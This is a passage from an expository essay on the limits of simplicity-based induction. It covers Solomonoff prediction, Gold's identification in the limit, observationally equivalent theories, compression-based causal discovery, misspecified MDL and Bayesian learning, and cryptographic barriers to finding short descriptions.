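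However, in Solomonoff's theory the weight depends on the reference machine and need not be 0.1. A weight of 2^(−13) would give a limit of 13 bits. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as such an average would. Three others kept falling further behind, which makes a small limit unlikely for them but does not rule out a larger one.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether any weighted average of 177,591 simple rules could produce the models' predictions. In 80 of 91 tests, none could, because the models gave some probability to sequences that none of the rules produces. Solomonoff's own predictor would also fail this test, because it includes every program, not just these rules.

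## Different processes that produce the same data

The programs that Vafa's and Liu's groups used to simulate orbits trace the same ellipse for a single planet, although one solves Kepler's equation and the other calculates the star's pull step by step. With small enough steps and the same rounding, they would produce identical files of positions. A method that uses only the file must give the same answer for both programs, so if it identifies one as the source, it will be wrong whenever the other produced the file.

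This is a problem for identifying the process that actually produced the data, but not for predicting the next position, since both programs do that equally well.

### Gold's criterion

E. Mark Gold defined identification exactly in 1967, in a study of how a learner could acquire a language from examples. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the definition. A language is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless list of sentences from the language, in any order and with repetitions allowed, in which every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is always right. It does not have to know that it has reached that point. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every such list for every language in the class.

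Some classes are impossible to learn in this sense. One example, with whole numbers in place of sentences, is the class that contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose the learner sees only 1s until it guesses {1}, then 1s and 2s until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If it never makes one of these guesses, it has failed to identify that finite set. If it makes them all, it changes its guess forever on a list that contains every positive whole number, so it never identifies the infinite set. If the class left out the infinite set, the learner could succeed by always guessing the set that ends at the largest number seen so far.

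Gold also used identification by enumeration, in which the learner goes through a list of hypotheses and guesses the first one that fits the data so far. The same method works for programs that print endless sequences, as long as the programs on the list never stall. Each wrong program eventually prints a wrong bit, so the learner settles on the first program with the right output. If the list is ordered from shortest to longest, that program is the shortest one that prints the sequence. But if several programs print the sequence, the learner settles on the same one regardless of which one produced the data.

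Barron and Cover's theorem about two-part codes has a similar limit. It guarantees that the shortest code eventually identifies the true distribution, but knowing the distribution doesn't distinguish between two mechanisms that give every data set the same probability.

### Two programs with one output

Solomonoff's convergence theorem guarantees good forecasts even if the predictor never settles on one program. Sterkenburg describes how to update a weighted average of predictors by multiplying each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Two predictors that always give the same probabilities therefore keep the same ratio of weights.

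Suppose program A repeats the pattern 0001, while program B counts the steps and prints a 1 whenever the count is divisible by 4. Let A take 30 bits and B 33. Their weights start in the ratio

2^(−30) / 2^(−33) = 8,

and both give probability 1 to every bit of 00010001…, so the ratio is still 8 after a million bits. If these are the only programs that print the sequence, A's share of the weight approaches 8/9 and B's approaches 1/9. The forecasts become perfect, but the average gives A the same 8/9 even if B produced the data.

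Vitányi and Li note that for many families of hypotheses, such as biased coins, we can expect the probability to concentrate on the true hypothesis as the data grow. This happens because coins with different biases eventually produce different data, which A and B never do.

### Newton's and Hamilton's mechanics

Physics has its own examples of different descriptions with the same output. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton rewrote Newton's mechanics in terms of energy. For a body of mass m moving along a line, with potential energy V(x) at position x, Newton's law is

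m × acceleration = −dV/dx.

Hamilton's version starts from the total energy, H = p²/2m + V(x), where p is the momentum, and has two equations:

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −dV/dx.

The first equation makes p equal to mass times velocity. Substituting this into the second gives Newton's law, and reversing the steps recovers Hamilton's equations. Any prediction from one version therefore follows from the other, so no measurement of a planet can be evidence for one over the other. Newton's law also covers forces such as friction, which Hamilton's standard equations do not, but the planets' gravity is not such a force.

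Whether Newton's or Hamilton's version is shorter depends on the notation. Newton's is shorter in a language with a symbol for acceleration, and Hamilton's is shorter in one with his two equations built in. The two are better regarded as one hypothesis in two notations, so it would be odd to conclude from their lengths that one of them is the real process behind the orbits.

### The Earth or the Sun at the centre

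Let **e** and **p** be the positions of the Earth and another planet relative to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, the planet's position as seen from the Earth is **p** − **e**. In the system Brahe preferred, the Earth stands still, the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. This puts the Sun at −**e** and the planet at −**e** + **p**, which is the same position as in Copernicus's system. Brahe's tables of angles could therefore never show which system was correct. Compressing the tables would not help, because both systems need the same two orbits.

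Compression gives a reason to prefer Copernicus's or Tycho's system to Ptolemy's. Ptolemy gave each planet its own pair of circles, and the observed angles determine only the ratio of their radii. For Mars he used radii of 60 and 39.5, whose ratio, 1.52, is Mars's distance from the Sun in astronomical units. In the other two systems, one circle of every pair is the same yearly orbit, so a description needs to state it only once, and the ratios then give the relative distances of all the planets.

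Later measurements distinguished between the three systems. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus stayed between the Earth and the Sun, so it could never look nearly full. Galileo saw a nearly full Venus through his telescope in 1610, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Brahe's. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. In 1838, Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about 0.3 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni.

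Brahe's system is consistent with even this if the stars share the Sun's yearly motion. All distances and directions are then the same as in Copernicus's system, so measuring them further can't distinguish the two. The remaining argument for Copernicus's system comes from Newton's theory of forces, which explains the Earth's motion by the Sun's pull but gives no reason why the Sun and every star should move together around a stationary Earth.

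### Causal graphs that imply the same correlations

A causal graph represents variables as points and direct causes as arrows. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) starts from the causal Markov condition, the usual assumption that connects such graphs to data. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it does not affect give us no further information about it.

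Different graphs can imply the same pattern of independence. X and Z are independent once we know Y in all three of the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. These graphs are Markov equivalent, so tests of independence cannot distinguish them. The graph X → Y ← Z implies a different pattern, in which X and Z are independent until we know Y.

With only two correlated variables, such tests cannot determine the direction at all. The joint probability can always be written in two ways:

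P(x) P(y|x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y).

A code that encodes x and then y is exactly as long as one that encodes y and then x, whatever the data. More data of the same kind cannot make one code shorter than the other.

An intervention can. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, define X as a cause of Y if forcing X to take different values changes the probabilities of Y. Two experiments then separate the main possibilities:

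| Relation | Does setting X change Y? | Does setting Y change X? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Yes | No | Altitude and temperature |
| Y causes X | No | Yes | Temperature and altitude |
| Each causes the other | Yes | Yes | Global temperature and sea ice |
| Hidden common cause | No | No | Storks and human births, which both depend on a country's land area |

*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) illustrates the first case with a thought experiment. Turning on the heating in every house would warm a city without changing its altitude, while lifting the city into the air would cool it. Such experiments are often impossible, so researchers try to infer the direction of causation from data collected without intervening.

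### The algorithmic Markov condition

Janzing and Schölkopf replaced statistical independence with description length. If two people each write down the same 1,000 bits, we suspect that they communicated, but not if the bits turn out to be the start of π, because both could have thought of it. The length of the match is therefore a poor measure. A better one is the number of bits saved by describing the two strings together,

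I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

When two strings compress to a much shorter length together than separately, one influenced the other or they have a common cause. The algorithmic Markov condition extends this idea to a whole causal graph. Under this condition, the length of the shortest description of all the observations equals, up to a constant, the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each observation given its direct causes. The causes must be given in their most compressed form.

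Marx and Vreeken point out that this condition still cannot show which of two variables is the cause, because K(x, y) divides equally well in either order. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add the premise that the probability distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns cause into effect contain no information about each other, so knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues consider this plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it". *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of a ball on a track, where the starting position is the cause and the speed at the bottom is the effect. We can change how often the ball starts from each position without touching the track, but it is hard to change the distribution of speeds without also changing how likely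 each starting position is for a given speed.

The premise implies that the true direction has the shorter factored description:

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect|cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause|effect)),

up to a constant. Either pair of distributions is enough to calculate the joint distribution, so neither sum can be smaller than the joint distribution's own complexity. Under the premise, the sum for the true direction equals that complexity.

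One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples shows why describing data against the causal direction can take more bits. Suppose two machines make equal numbers of bolts, with lengths that follow bell curves centred at μ + λ and μ − λ, both of width σ. Describing the causal direction, from machine to length, takes the three numbers μ, λ and σ. Describing the reverse direction starts with the overall distribution of lengths, which has two humps and takes all three numbers. It also includes the probability that a bolt of a given length came from the first machine, an S-shaped curve that takes μ again and the ratio λ/σ². At 10 bits per number, the causal description takes 30 bits and the reverse takes 50. If length determined the machine, it would be a strange coincidence for the S-curve's parameters to match those of the length distribution so exactly.

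However, the 20-bit difference exists only if we describe the two parts separately. The three numbers that describe the two humps also determine the S-curve, so the shortest description of the whole is 30 bits in either direction. The method therefore relies on a premise about how nature is divided into parts, as well as on compression.

The difference between the two sums is also limited. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the longer sum is at most twice the shorter one, up to a constant. Marx and Vreeken prove that the data themselves take the same expected number of bits in both directions, so the difference does not grow as data accumulate.

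### Scores on cause-effect benchmarks

Practical programs replace Kolmogorov complexity with codes for limited families of distributions, so the data themselves can take more bits to encode in one causal direction than in the other. One common family assumes additive noise, meaning that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Suppose the cause and the noise are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect is their sum. The effect then has the same spread for every value of the cause. But an effect near 0 or 2 almost fixes the cause, while an effect of 1 leaves it anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that assumes the same noise for every input therefore fits only the true direction, from cause to effect.

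The standard test is the Tübingen collection, which *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes as the only widely accepted one with real data. It now has 108 pairs of variables, with causal directions based on expert knowledge. Guessing would score about 50%. Mooij and colleagues, who compiled the collection, got 63% ± 10% with one of their best methods. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) tested five methods that compare description lengths or a Bayesian equivalent, and got accuracies from 59% to 73%.

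In *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), an ordinary file compressor did about as well as the specialized methods. The program sorts the values of Y by X, takes the differences between neighbours and compresses them with bz2. It then does the same with X and Y exchanged. If Y is a smooth function of X plus noise, sorting by X should leave small differences that compress well. The program scored 74.7% on 102 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 85%. On a common set of 100 pairs, it scored 76.0% and SLOPE, one of the best description-length methods, scored 77.2%. SLOPE's published figure of 82.4% excludes pairs on which it made no decision.

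These scores are above chance, but they only weakly support Janzing and Schölkopf's theory, which compares descriptions of the cause as well as the mechanism. When Brogueira and Figueiredo tested four existing methods using only their descriptions of the cause, the scores were between 49% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The methods' success therefore came mostly from how well a curve fits in each direction. Brogueira and Figueiredo's own method describes the cause in more detail, and both descriptions contributed to its score.

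Stienstra's compressor also failed a test based on the theory. Reversible functions without noise should give no sign of direction, so accuracy should be about 50%. It was 0% for a cubic function and 78% for an S-shaped one, because of how the program rounds the values. On categorical data, the compressor was always right when the effect was an exact function of the cause, and always wrong when the same cause could randomly produce different effects. SLOPE had the opposite pattern. Stienstra concludes that the compressor's score detects "which conditional is more deterministic, not which side is cause".

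On one set of simulated pairs, Brogueira and Figueiredo found that SLOPE identified the correct causal direction only 7% of the time, while two other methods were right every time. SLOPE's result is far worse than chance, so it had found a real asymmetry but drawn the opposite conclusion from it. The direction that looks simpler depends on the family of models used.

### Where the independence premise fails

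In one important case the premise holds but does not help tell cause from effect. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and both follow bell curves with variance 1. Then X = Y/2 + M is equally true, where Y has variance 2 and M is independent of Y with variance 1/2. Both equations describe a straight line with bell-curve noise, and both need the same number of constants. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), the Tübingen pairs that a statistical test left undecided had an average correlation of 0.49, a sign of linear relations.

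The premise fails when one mechanism is adjusted to another. Suppose a house's indoor temperature is the outdoor temperature plus twice the heating power, and a controller sets the power to half the difference between 20 degrees and the outdoor temperature. The house is then always at 20 degrees. Heating and indoor temperature are unrelated in the data, although one causes the other, and "indoors it is 20 degrees" compresses the indoor temperatures very well. The controller's rule contains the same factor of two as the physics of the house, so the two mechanisms share information. Switching off the heating would reveal the causal link.

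This house violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent in the data only when the causal graph requires it. Janzing and Schölkopf cite a proof that their premise implies faithfulness, so the premise fails whenever faithfulness does. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2021), in *A weaker faithfulness assumption based on triple interactions*, list cancelling influences like those in the house among several ways faithfulness can fail. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, describes another way, which occurs in self-regulating systems such as the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Weinberger expects such violations to be widespread, and *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (2022) argues that they are highly likely in evolved systems that maintain an equilibrium.

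Janzing and Schölkopf would take the shared factor of two as evidence of a further causal link, for example through an engineer who designed the controller for that house. This reading is sensible, but it means rejecting every graph of the original variables instead of choosing one.

A hidden common cause can mislead the practical methods in a similar way. In Stienstra's simulations, the compressor found the direction in 89% of pairs where one variable caused the other, but did no better than chance when a third variable caused both. Its scores were much closer to zero in the second case, which gives some warning, but SLOPE's scores were not.

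### Is the shorter description more likely to be true?

When two hypotheses imply the same data, the data cannot change their relative probability. Any preference for the shorter one must come from the prior, and a different choice of reference machine can reverse it. Sterkenburg describes a mainstream Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify in any absolute sense. On that view, the shorter description may be easier to use, but its length is not evidence for it. This seems right for Newton's and Hamilton's equations, since there is no further fact about which of them is correct.

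The opposing view is that nature tends to use simple parts, so the shorter description is more probable. *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals* (Lemeire and Janzing, 2013) uses this argument, based on Solomonoff's prior, to justify the independence premise. The argument then depends on whether the prior is justified, but for causal direction we can also test the preference for shorter descriptions on cases where the answer is known.

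The Tübingen scores are such a check. If the preferred direction is right 70% of the time, the preference gives odds of 7 to 3, or about 1.2 bits of evidence. Under a prior based on program length, the 20-bit difference between the two descriptions of the bolts would give odds of about a million to one. The benchmark therefore supports preferring the shorter description, but far less strongly than such a prior would, and only for pairs similar to those in the collection.

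Data from changing conditions can provide stronger evidence. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that passively observing an unchanging source generally doesn't reveal independent mechanisms, but that changes affecting one mechanism at a time favour descriptions that match the mechanisms. If the factory begins to make 80% of its bolts on the first machine, only the machines' shares change in the causal direction, and each machine's bolts keep the same distribution of lengths. In the other direction, both the overall distribution of lengths and the S-curve change. After ten such changes, at 10 bits per number, the separate descriptions need another 100 bits in the causal direction and 200 in the other. Someone defending the wrong direction would have to claim that two supposedly separate mechanisms changed together ten times in exactly matching ways.

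## When the true process is not among the hypotheses

Barron and Cover's theorem and Solomonoff's convergence theorem both require the true source of the data to be among the hypotheses. The true source is rarely among the hypotheses of a program that people can run. Statisticians call this misspecification.

A usable program searches a limited list of hypotheses, such as polynomials with rounded coefficients or formulas of up to ten symbols. Even a list that contains the right formula can be misspecified, because a hypothesis also has to describe the errors. The code for the ten readings on a line assumed the same typical error size for all of them. If an astronomer observes on both clear and hazy nights, an ellipse with one fixed error size is a false hypothesis, even if the orbit is an exact ellipse. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the assumed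 model almost never exactly represents how the data arose. More data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not correct misspecification.

### Settling for the best hypothesis available

When the list of hypotheses is short, the method eventually finds the best one on it, meaning the one that takes the fewest bits per observation on average, even if the true process is not listed. Suppose the list contains only coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the true bias is 0.6. Each 1 takes two fewer bits with the code for 0.8 than with the code for 0.2, and each 0 takes two more, so the code for 0.8 saves 0.4 bits per toss on average and eventually gives the shorter total. After 50 tosses, there is still about a 10% chance that its total is not shorter, compared with about two in a million if the true bias were 0.8.

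If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally wrong. An excess of 100 heads or tails is ordinary in 10,000 tosses, and it makes one code 200 bits shorter than the other. That difference would be overwhelming evidence if one of the two biases had to be true, but here it is due to chance.

Jewson reviews theorems showing that Bayesian learning settles on the best available hypothesis, but only under technical conditions. Which hypothesis is best can also depend heavily on a few bad readings. If errors are assumed to follow a bell curve, a reading off by ten times the typical error adds 72 bits to the code length, so removing it may change which hypothesis is best.

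### A good classifier that never wins

A classifier is a rule that uses an example's features to label it 0 or 1. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford proved that MDL and Bayesian learning can keep selecting bad classifiers no matter how much data they are given, even when a much better one is among the hypotheses.

Their list has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose 40% of the examples are easy and every classifier labels them correctly. On the other 60%, each bad classifier is right half the time, independently of the others, while the good one is right two-thirds of the time. The error rate is therefore 20% for the good classifier and 30% for each bad one.

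The standard way to turn a classifier into a code assumes that the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example. The good classifier makes about 200 errors on 1,000 examples, so using it to encode the labels takes 1,000 × H(0.2) = 722 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. A given bad classifier has only a 2^(−600) chance of getting all 600 hard labels right, but the list is infinite, so one of the first 2^600 or so will probably do it. Stating that classifier's number on the list takes a little over 600 bits, and no further bits are needed for the labels.

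| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the labels | Errors on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier, one error rate | a few | 722 | 20% |
| Luckiest bad classifier | just over 600 | 0 | 30% |
| Good classifier, separate rates for easy and hard examples (not on the list) | a few dozen | 551 | 20% |

MDL chooses the bad classifier. With a million examples, the totals are about 722,000 bits for the good classifier and 600,000 for a bad one, so MDL chooses a bad classifier again, though a different one. Grünwald and Langford show that full Bayesian learning, which averages over the classifiers, fails in the same way if the bad ones are slightly worse than chance on hard examples.

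The winning classifier's code is in effect a list of the 600 hard labels. It is shorter because it uses no bits on the easy examples, whereas the good classifier's code has to allow for errors on every example. The last row of the table shows that the good classifier would win if the hypotheses allowed it two error rates.

The short code does show that something is wrong. If the good classifier really had the same 20% error rate on every example, the probability that a code fixed beforehand would save 100 bits over the classifier's own code would be below 2^(−100).

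Grünwald and Langford prove that if the best error rate is μ, the methods can get stuck at any rate below H(μ)/2. That is up to 36% when the best rate is 20%, and up to 4% when it is 1%. Bayesian learning cannot do worse than H(μ) on average, or 8% when the best rate is 1%. This is because, as in Leike's bound on mistakes, each wrong guess takes at least one bit, and the total number of bits cannot be much larger than the good classifier's.

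The result depends on how the code numbers the classifiers. If stating the number k took 2 log₂ k bits instead of about log₂ k, the lucky classifier would need 1,200 bits and the good one would win. Such choices matter less as data accumulate if the true process is among the hypotheses, but here they keep mattering however much data there is. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their way of turning classifiers into codes is more common for classifiers with graded outputs than for those that output only 0 or 1. For decision trees, the usual method allows a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the problem.

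### Fitting fifty variables to four

Something similar happens in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus noise. The hypotheses used up to 50 or 100 variables and assumed the same amount of noise at every point. But at about half the points, every variable and the outcome were exactly zero, and the rest had twice the average noise variance. The hypotheses still included the correct four-variable formula, and the noiseless points lay exactly on it.

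Bayesian learning nevertheless preferred formulas with far too many variables. The longer version of the study, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), reports that its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times that of the best hypothesis until there were about 100 data points. In a variant with polynomials, the correct answer was the constant zero, but after 50 data points the most probable polynomial had a degree of about 50, the highest allowed.

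Bayesian learning eventually recovered, but it needed many more data points with 100 variables available than with 50. When the noise really was the same everywhere, it did very well, and the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that Bayesian learning might never recover with unlimited variables and varying noise, though the experiments cannot prove this. In the 2014 version of the paper, cross-validation and two standard formulas for penalizing extra variables, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems with these data.

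An average of bad hypotheses can compress data better than the best single hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and the hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9. The best of these is 0.4, at 1.03 bits per toss, while 0.1 and 0.9 take 1.74 bits each. But an equal average of the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 is 1/2, which takes 1 bit. This advantage cannot last with these three hypotheses, because the weight soon moves to 0.4. With dozens of variables, there are so many bad hypotheses that it can last much longer.

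In the polynomial variant, the average forecast was very narrow at the noiseless points and wide elsewhere. No single hypothesis allowed this combination. The average forecast saved more bits at the noiseless points than it lost at the others, where the curve was in the wrong place. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In a run of the main experiment, the average forecast was at least 43 bits ahead of the best single hypothesis after about 90 points. If the assumptions had been true, the chance of this would have been less than one in ten trillion.

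### Giving the data less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to multiply the code length of the data by a learning rate η below 1. For a two-part code, the method then minimizes

L(H) + η L(D|H).

With η = 1/2, the good classifier in the table scores about 361, and the luckiest bad one scores over 600. Bad classifiers with lower numbers and some errors score lower than that, but none gets below about 410. In regression, a small enough η makes the method equivalent to ordinary Bayesian learning with a modified list that contains the truth. A smaller η also slows learning, roughly in proportion to 1/η.

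The right η depends on the unknown source. Choosing the value that gives the shortest code fails because it rewards hypercompression and so tends to select values near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, instead calculates the average number of bits that a single hypothesis, drawn at random according to the current weights, needs for the next observation. It adds up these averages over all observations and chooses the η with the smallest total. A single hypothesis cannot benefit from mixing its predictions with those of others, so the total is small only if most of the weight is on good hypotheses.

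In the experiments with varying noise, SafeBayes soon found the right number of variables. It needed about twice as many points as with constant noise, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With constant noise, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning in the main experiment.

Later researchers proposed other ways to set η, for example by requiring that the method's margins of error be right at their stated rate in repeated samples. Jewson reports that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the margins for all parameters at once. In the supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that SafeBayes, and learning rates in general, cannot fix some problems caused by misspecification.

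Grünwald and Langford describe a method for classifiers that always approaches the best error rate on the list. It minimizes

(error rate on the data) + √((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m),

where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of examples. If the good classifier has a prior of 1/2, it scores 0.26 in the example above and the luckiest bad one scores 0.46. The method still penalizes long descriptions, but it no longer looks for the shortest total.

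### Short codes and wrong guesses

The number of bits that a forecast needs to encode what happens is called its log loss. Other losses count different things, such as wrong guesses or squared errors. Two forecasters who predict rain on 100 days can rank differently by log loss and by wrong guesses:

| Forecaster | Probability given to what happened | Log loss | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on 80 days, 20% on 20 days | 72.2 bits | 20 |
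| B | 100% on 40 days, 49% on 60 days | 61.7 bits | 60 |

B compresses the weather record better, but A is more useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella. B saves many bits by correctly predicting 40 days with certainty, and it uses only slightly more than one bit on each day when it gives the actual outcome a probability just under 50%.

In linear regression, the two kinds of loss agree for single hypotheses. If the noise has variance σ², the expected log loss in natural units is

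(expected squared error) / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²),

so for a given σ² the hypothesis with the lowest log loss also has the lowest squared error. The formula does not apply to averages of hypotheses, which is why Bayesian learning could compress the regression data so well and predict them so badly.

Adding every average to the list would prevent hypercompression, because no average could then beat the best hypothesis on the list. But Grünwald and Langford point out that the hypothesis with the lowest log loss on the larger list may make more wrong guesses than the best original classifier. Someone who cares about a particular loss therefore has to take that loss into account when choosing a hypothesis.

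### The reply from Solomonoff's theory

Solomonoff's list contains every computable source, so it would include the good classifier with separate error rates. That hypothesis encodes the data in about 49 fewer bits per 1,000 examples than the luckiest bad classifier. Even if it took 200 extra bits to state, its total description would be shorter after about 4,000 examples.

The cost of this reply is that the universal predictor M is not computable, and misspecification returns with any computable substitute.

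The reply also assumes that the source is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who quipped that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that we will only ever meet computable sources.

If the source is not computable, the convergence theorem no longer applies. The regret bound still applies, and it can be enough for good forecasts, as with Leike's coin, whose bias no program can calculate. But the bound covers only log loss. Putnam's construction, applied to M, produces a sequence in which each bit is the one to which M gives the lower probability. M does not compress this sequence at all. By the regret bound, no computable predictor can save more than a fixed number of bits on it, so M is about as good as any of them by log loss. Yet M's best guess is wrong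 every time, while at any point either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" has been right at least half the time.

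## Regularities that feasible computation cannot find

Solomonoff's predictor M fails on the sequence Putnam constructs, which no computer can produce. If modern cryptography is secure, though, an ordinary laptop can produce a sequence on which every feasible predictor fails.

A cryptographic generator can turn a 128-bit seed into a gigabyte of output, or 8 billion bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a common design that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. If the generator's code takes 20,000 bits, the code and seed together are about 400,000 times shorter than the output, yet an ordinary file compressor cannot shorten the output at all.

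A cleverer compressor would not help. A generator is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin flips noticeably more often than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Suppose an efficient compressor saved 20 bits on half of the generator's outputs. By the counting argument, it would save that much on coin flips less than once in a million tries, so it could be used to tell the two apart, and the generator would not be secure.

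Feasible methods fail at prediction as well as compression. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. Leike's bound on mistakes implies that M would guess at most about 20,000 of the 8 billion bits wrongly, while a feasible predictor would get about half of them wrong.

Checking a proposed seed takes a fraction of a second, but there are 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

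Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. If P = NP, finding a seed is about as easy as checking one, and no generator is secure.

If secure generators exist, a failure to compress data is evidence only against the laws that the compressor would have found, such as a repeating pattern or a surplus of 1s. It is not evidence that the data have no law. The compressor fails on both coin flips and the generator's output, so its failure does not make either source more probable than the other.

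### Why nobody can certify the shortest description

The length of any program that prints a string x is an upper bound on K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x. To improve the bound, we can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has printed x and halted. Its length eventually reaches K(x), but we cannot tell when, because shorter programs may still be running and no general method can determine whether they will halt.

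No other method can compute K(x) for every x either. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could do it. A program of perhaps 10,200 bits could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above one million bits. But that string's complexity would be at most 10,200 bits, because a program of that length prints it.

In 1974 Chaitin turned this contradiction into a theorem about proof. For any consistent formal system (axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check) that is strong enough to verify computations, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. The proof uses a program that searches through all proofs in the system until it finds one that some string has a complexity above L, then prints that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms and rules and about log₂ L bits for the number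 L, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that the system had proved to need a longer program. The system could also verify, by following the computation, that this shorter program prints the string, so it would contradict itself.

According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. The counting argument proves that all but one in a million one-gigabyte strings have a complexity of at least 8 billion minus 20 bits. Yet we cannot prove that any particular one of these strings has a complexity of more than a few thousand bits. Stronger axioms can raise L, but the same argument then applies to the stronger system.

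Nobody can therefore prove that a long description is the shortest possible. If the best known program for a table of observations takes 50,000 bits, we can prove that it reproduces the table, but we cannot prove that every 10,000-bit program fails to. The exhaustive searches by Austel and Desmond avoid this problem because evaluating a formula always finishes, but a program outside their notation may still be shorter.

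### Limiting the running time

A time limit makes the shortest description computable. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. We can find it by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps each. Levin's version, Kt(x), has no fixed time limit. It minimizes the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds one bit. A 1,000-bit program that takes 2^30 steps scores 1,030, which is lower than the 1,100 for a 900-bit program that takes 2^200 steps.

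The gigabyte is still simple by both measures, because the generator runs quickly. The time limit applies to the program that prints the data, not to the search for that program. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, the search appears as MINKT, the problem of deciding, given x, s and t, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. MINKT is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed program by running it, so it can be solved efficiently if P = NP. If secure cryptography exists, MINKT is not in P. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm for MINKT would also solve every other problem in NP.

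Liu and Pass (2020) proved an exact connection between this problem and cryptography in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

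Liu and Pass proved that, for any polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with fixed ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that for some polynomial p and all large enough n, no efficient randomized algorithm computes K^t correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. For example, if p(n) = n² and n = 1,000 is large enough, every efficient algorithm is wrong on at least one in a million of the 1,000-bit strings.

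One half of the equivalence comes from a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for t steps and returns the length and the output. This function is easy to compute. Inverting it means finding a program of a given length that produces a given output within t steps. Someone who could do that for typical outputs could find the shortest program by trying each length in turn. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

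The other half starts from a secure generator. Its outputs have shorter descriptions than typical strings, so an algorithm that computed K^t would distinguish them from typical strings. But the algorithm may make some errors, and a generator that stretches 128 bits to a gigabyte has so few outputs that the algorithm could be wrong on all of them. A generator that stretches 990 bits to only 1,000 avoids this problem, because its outputs can make up nearly one in a thousand of all 1,000-bit strings.

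Measurements are not uniformly random strings, so a result about other sources is more relevant to the search for laws. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if an efficient program can sample from some source whose data are hard, on average, to compress almost optimally. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes such results from limits on what can be proved about randomness, and notes that nobody has derived one kind of limit from the other.

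### An efficient version of Solomonoff induction

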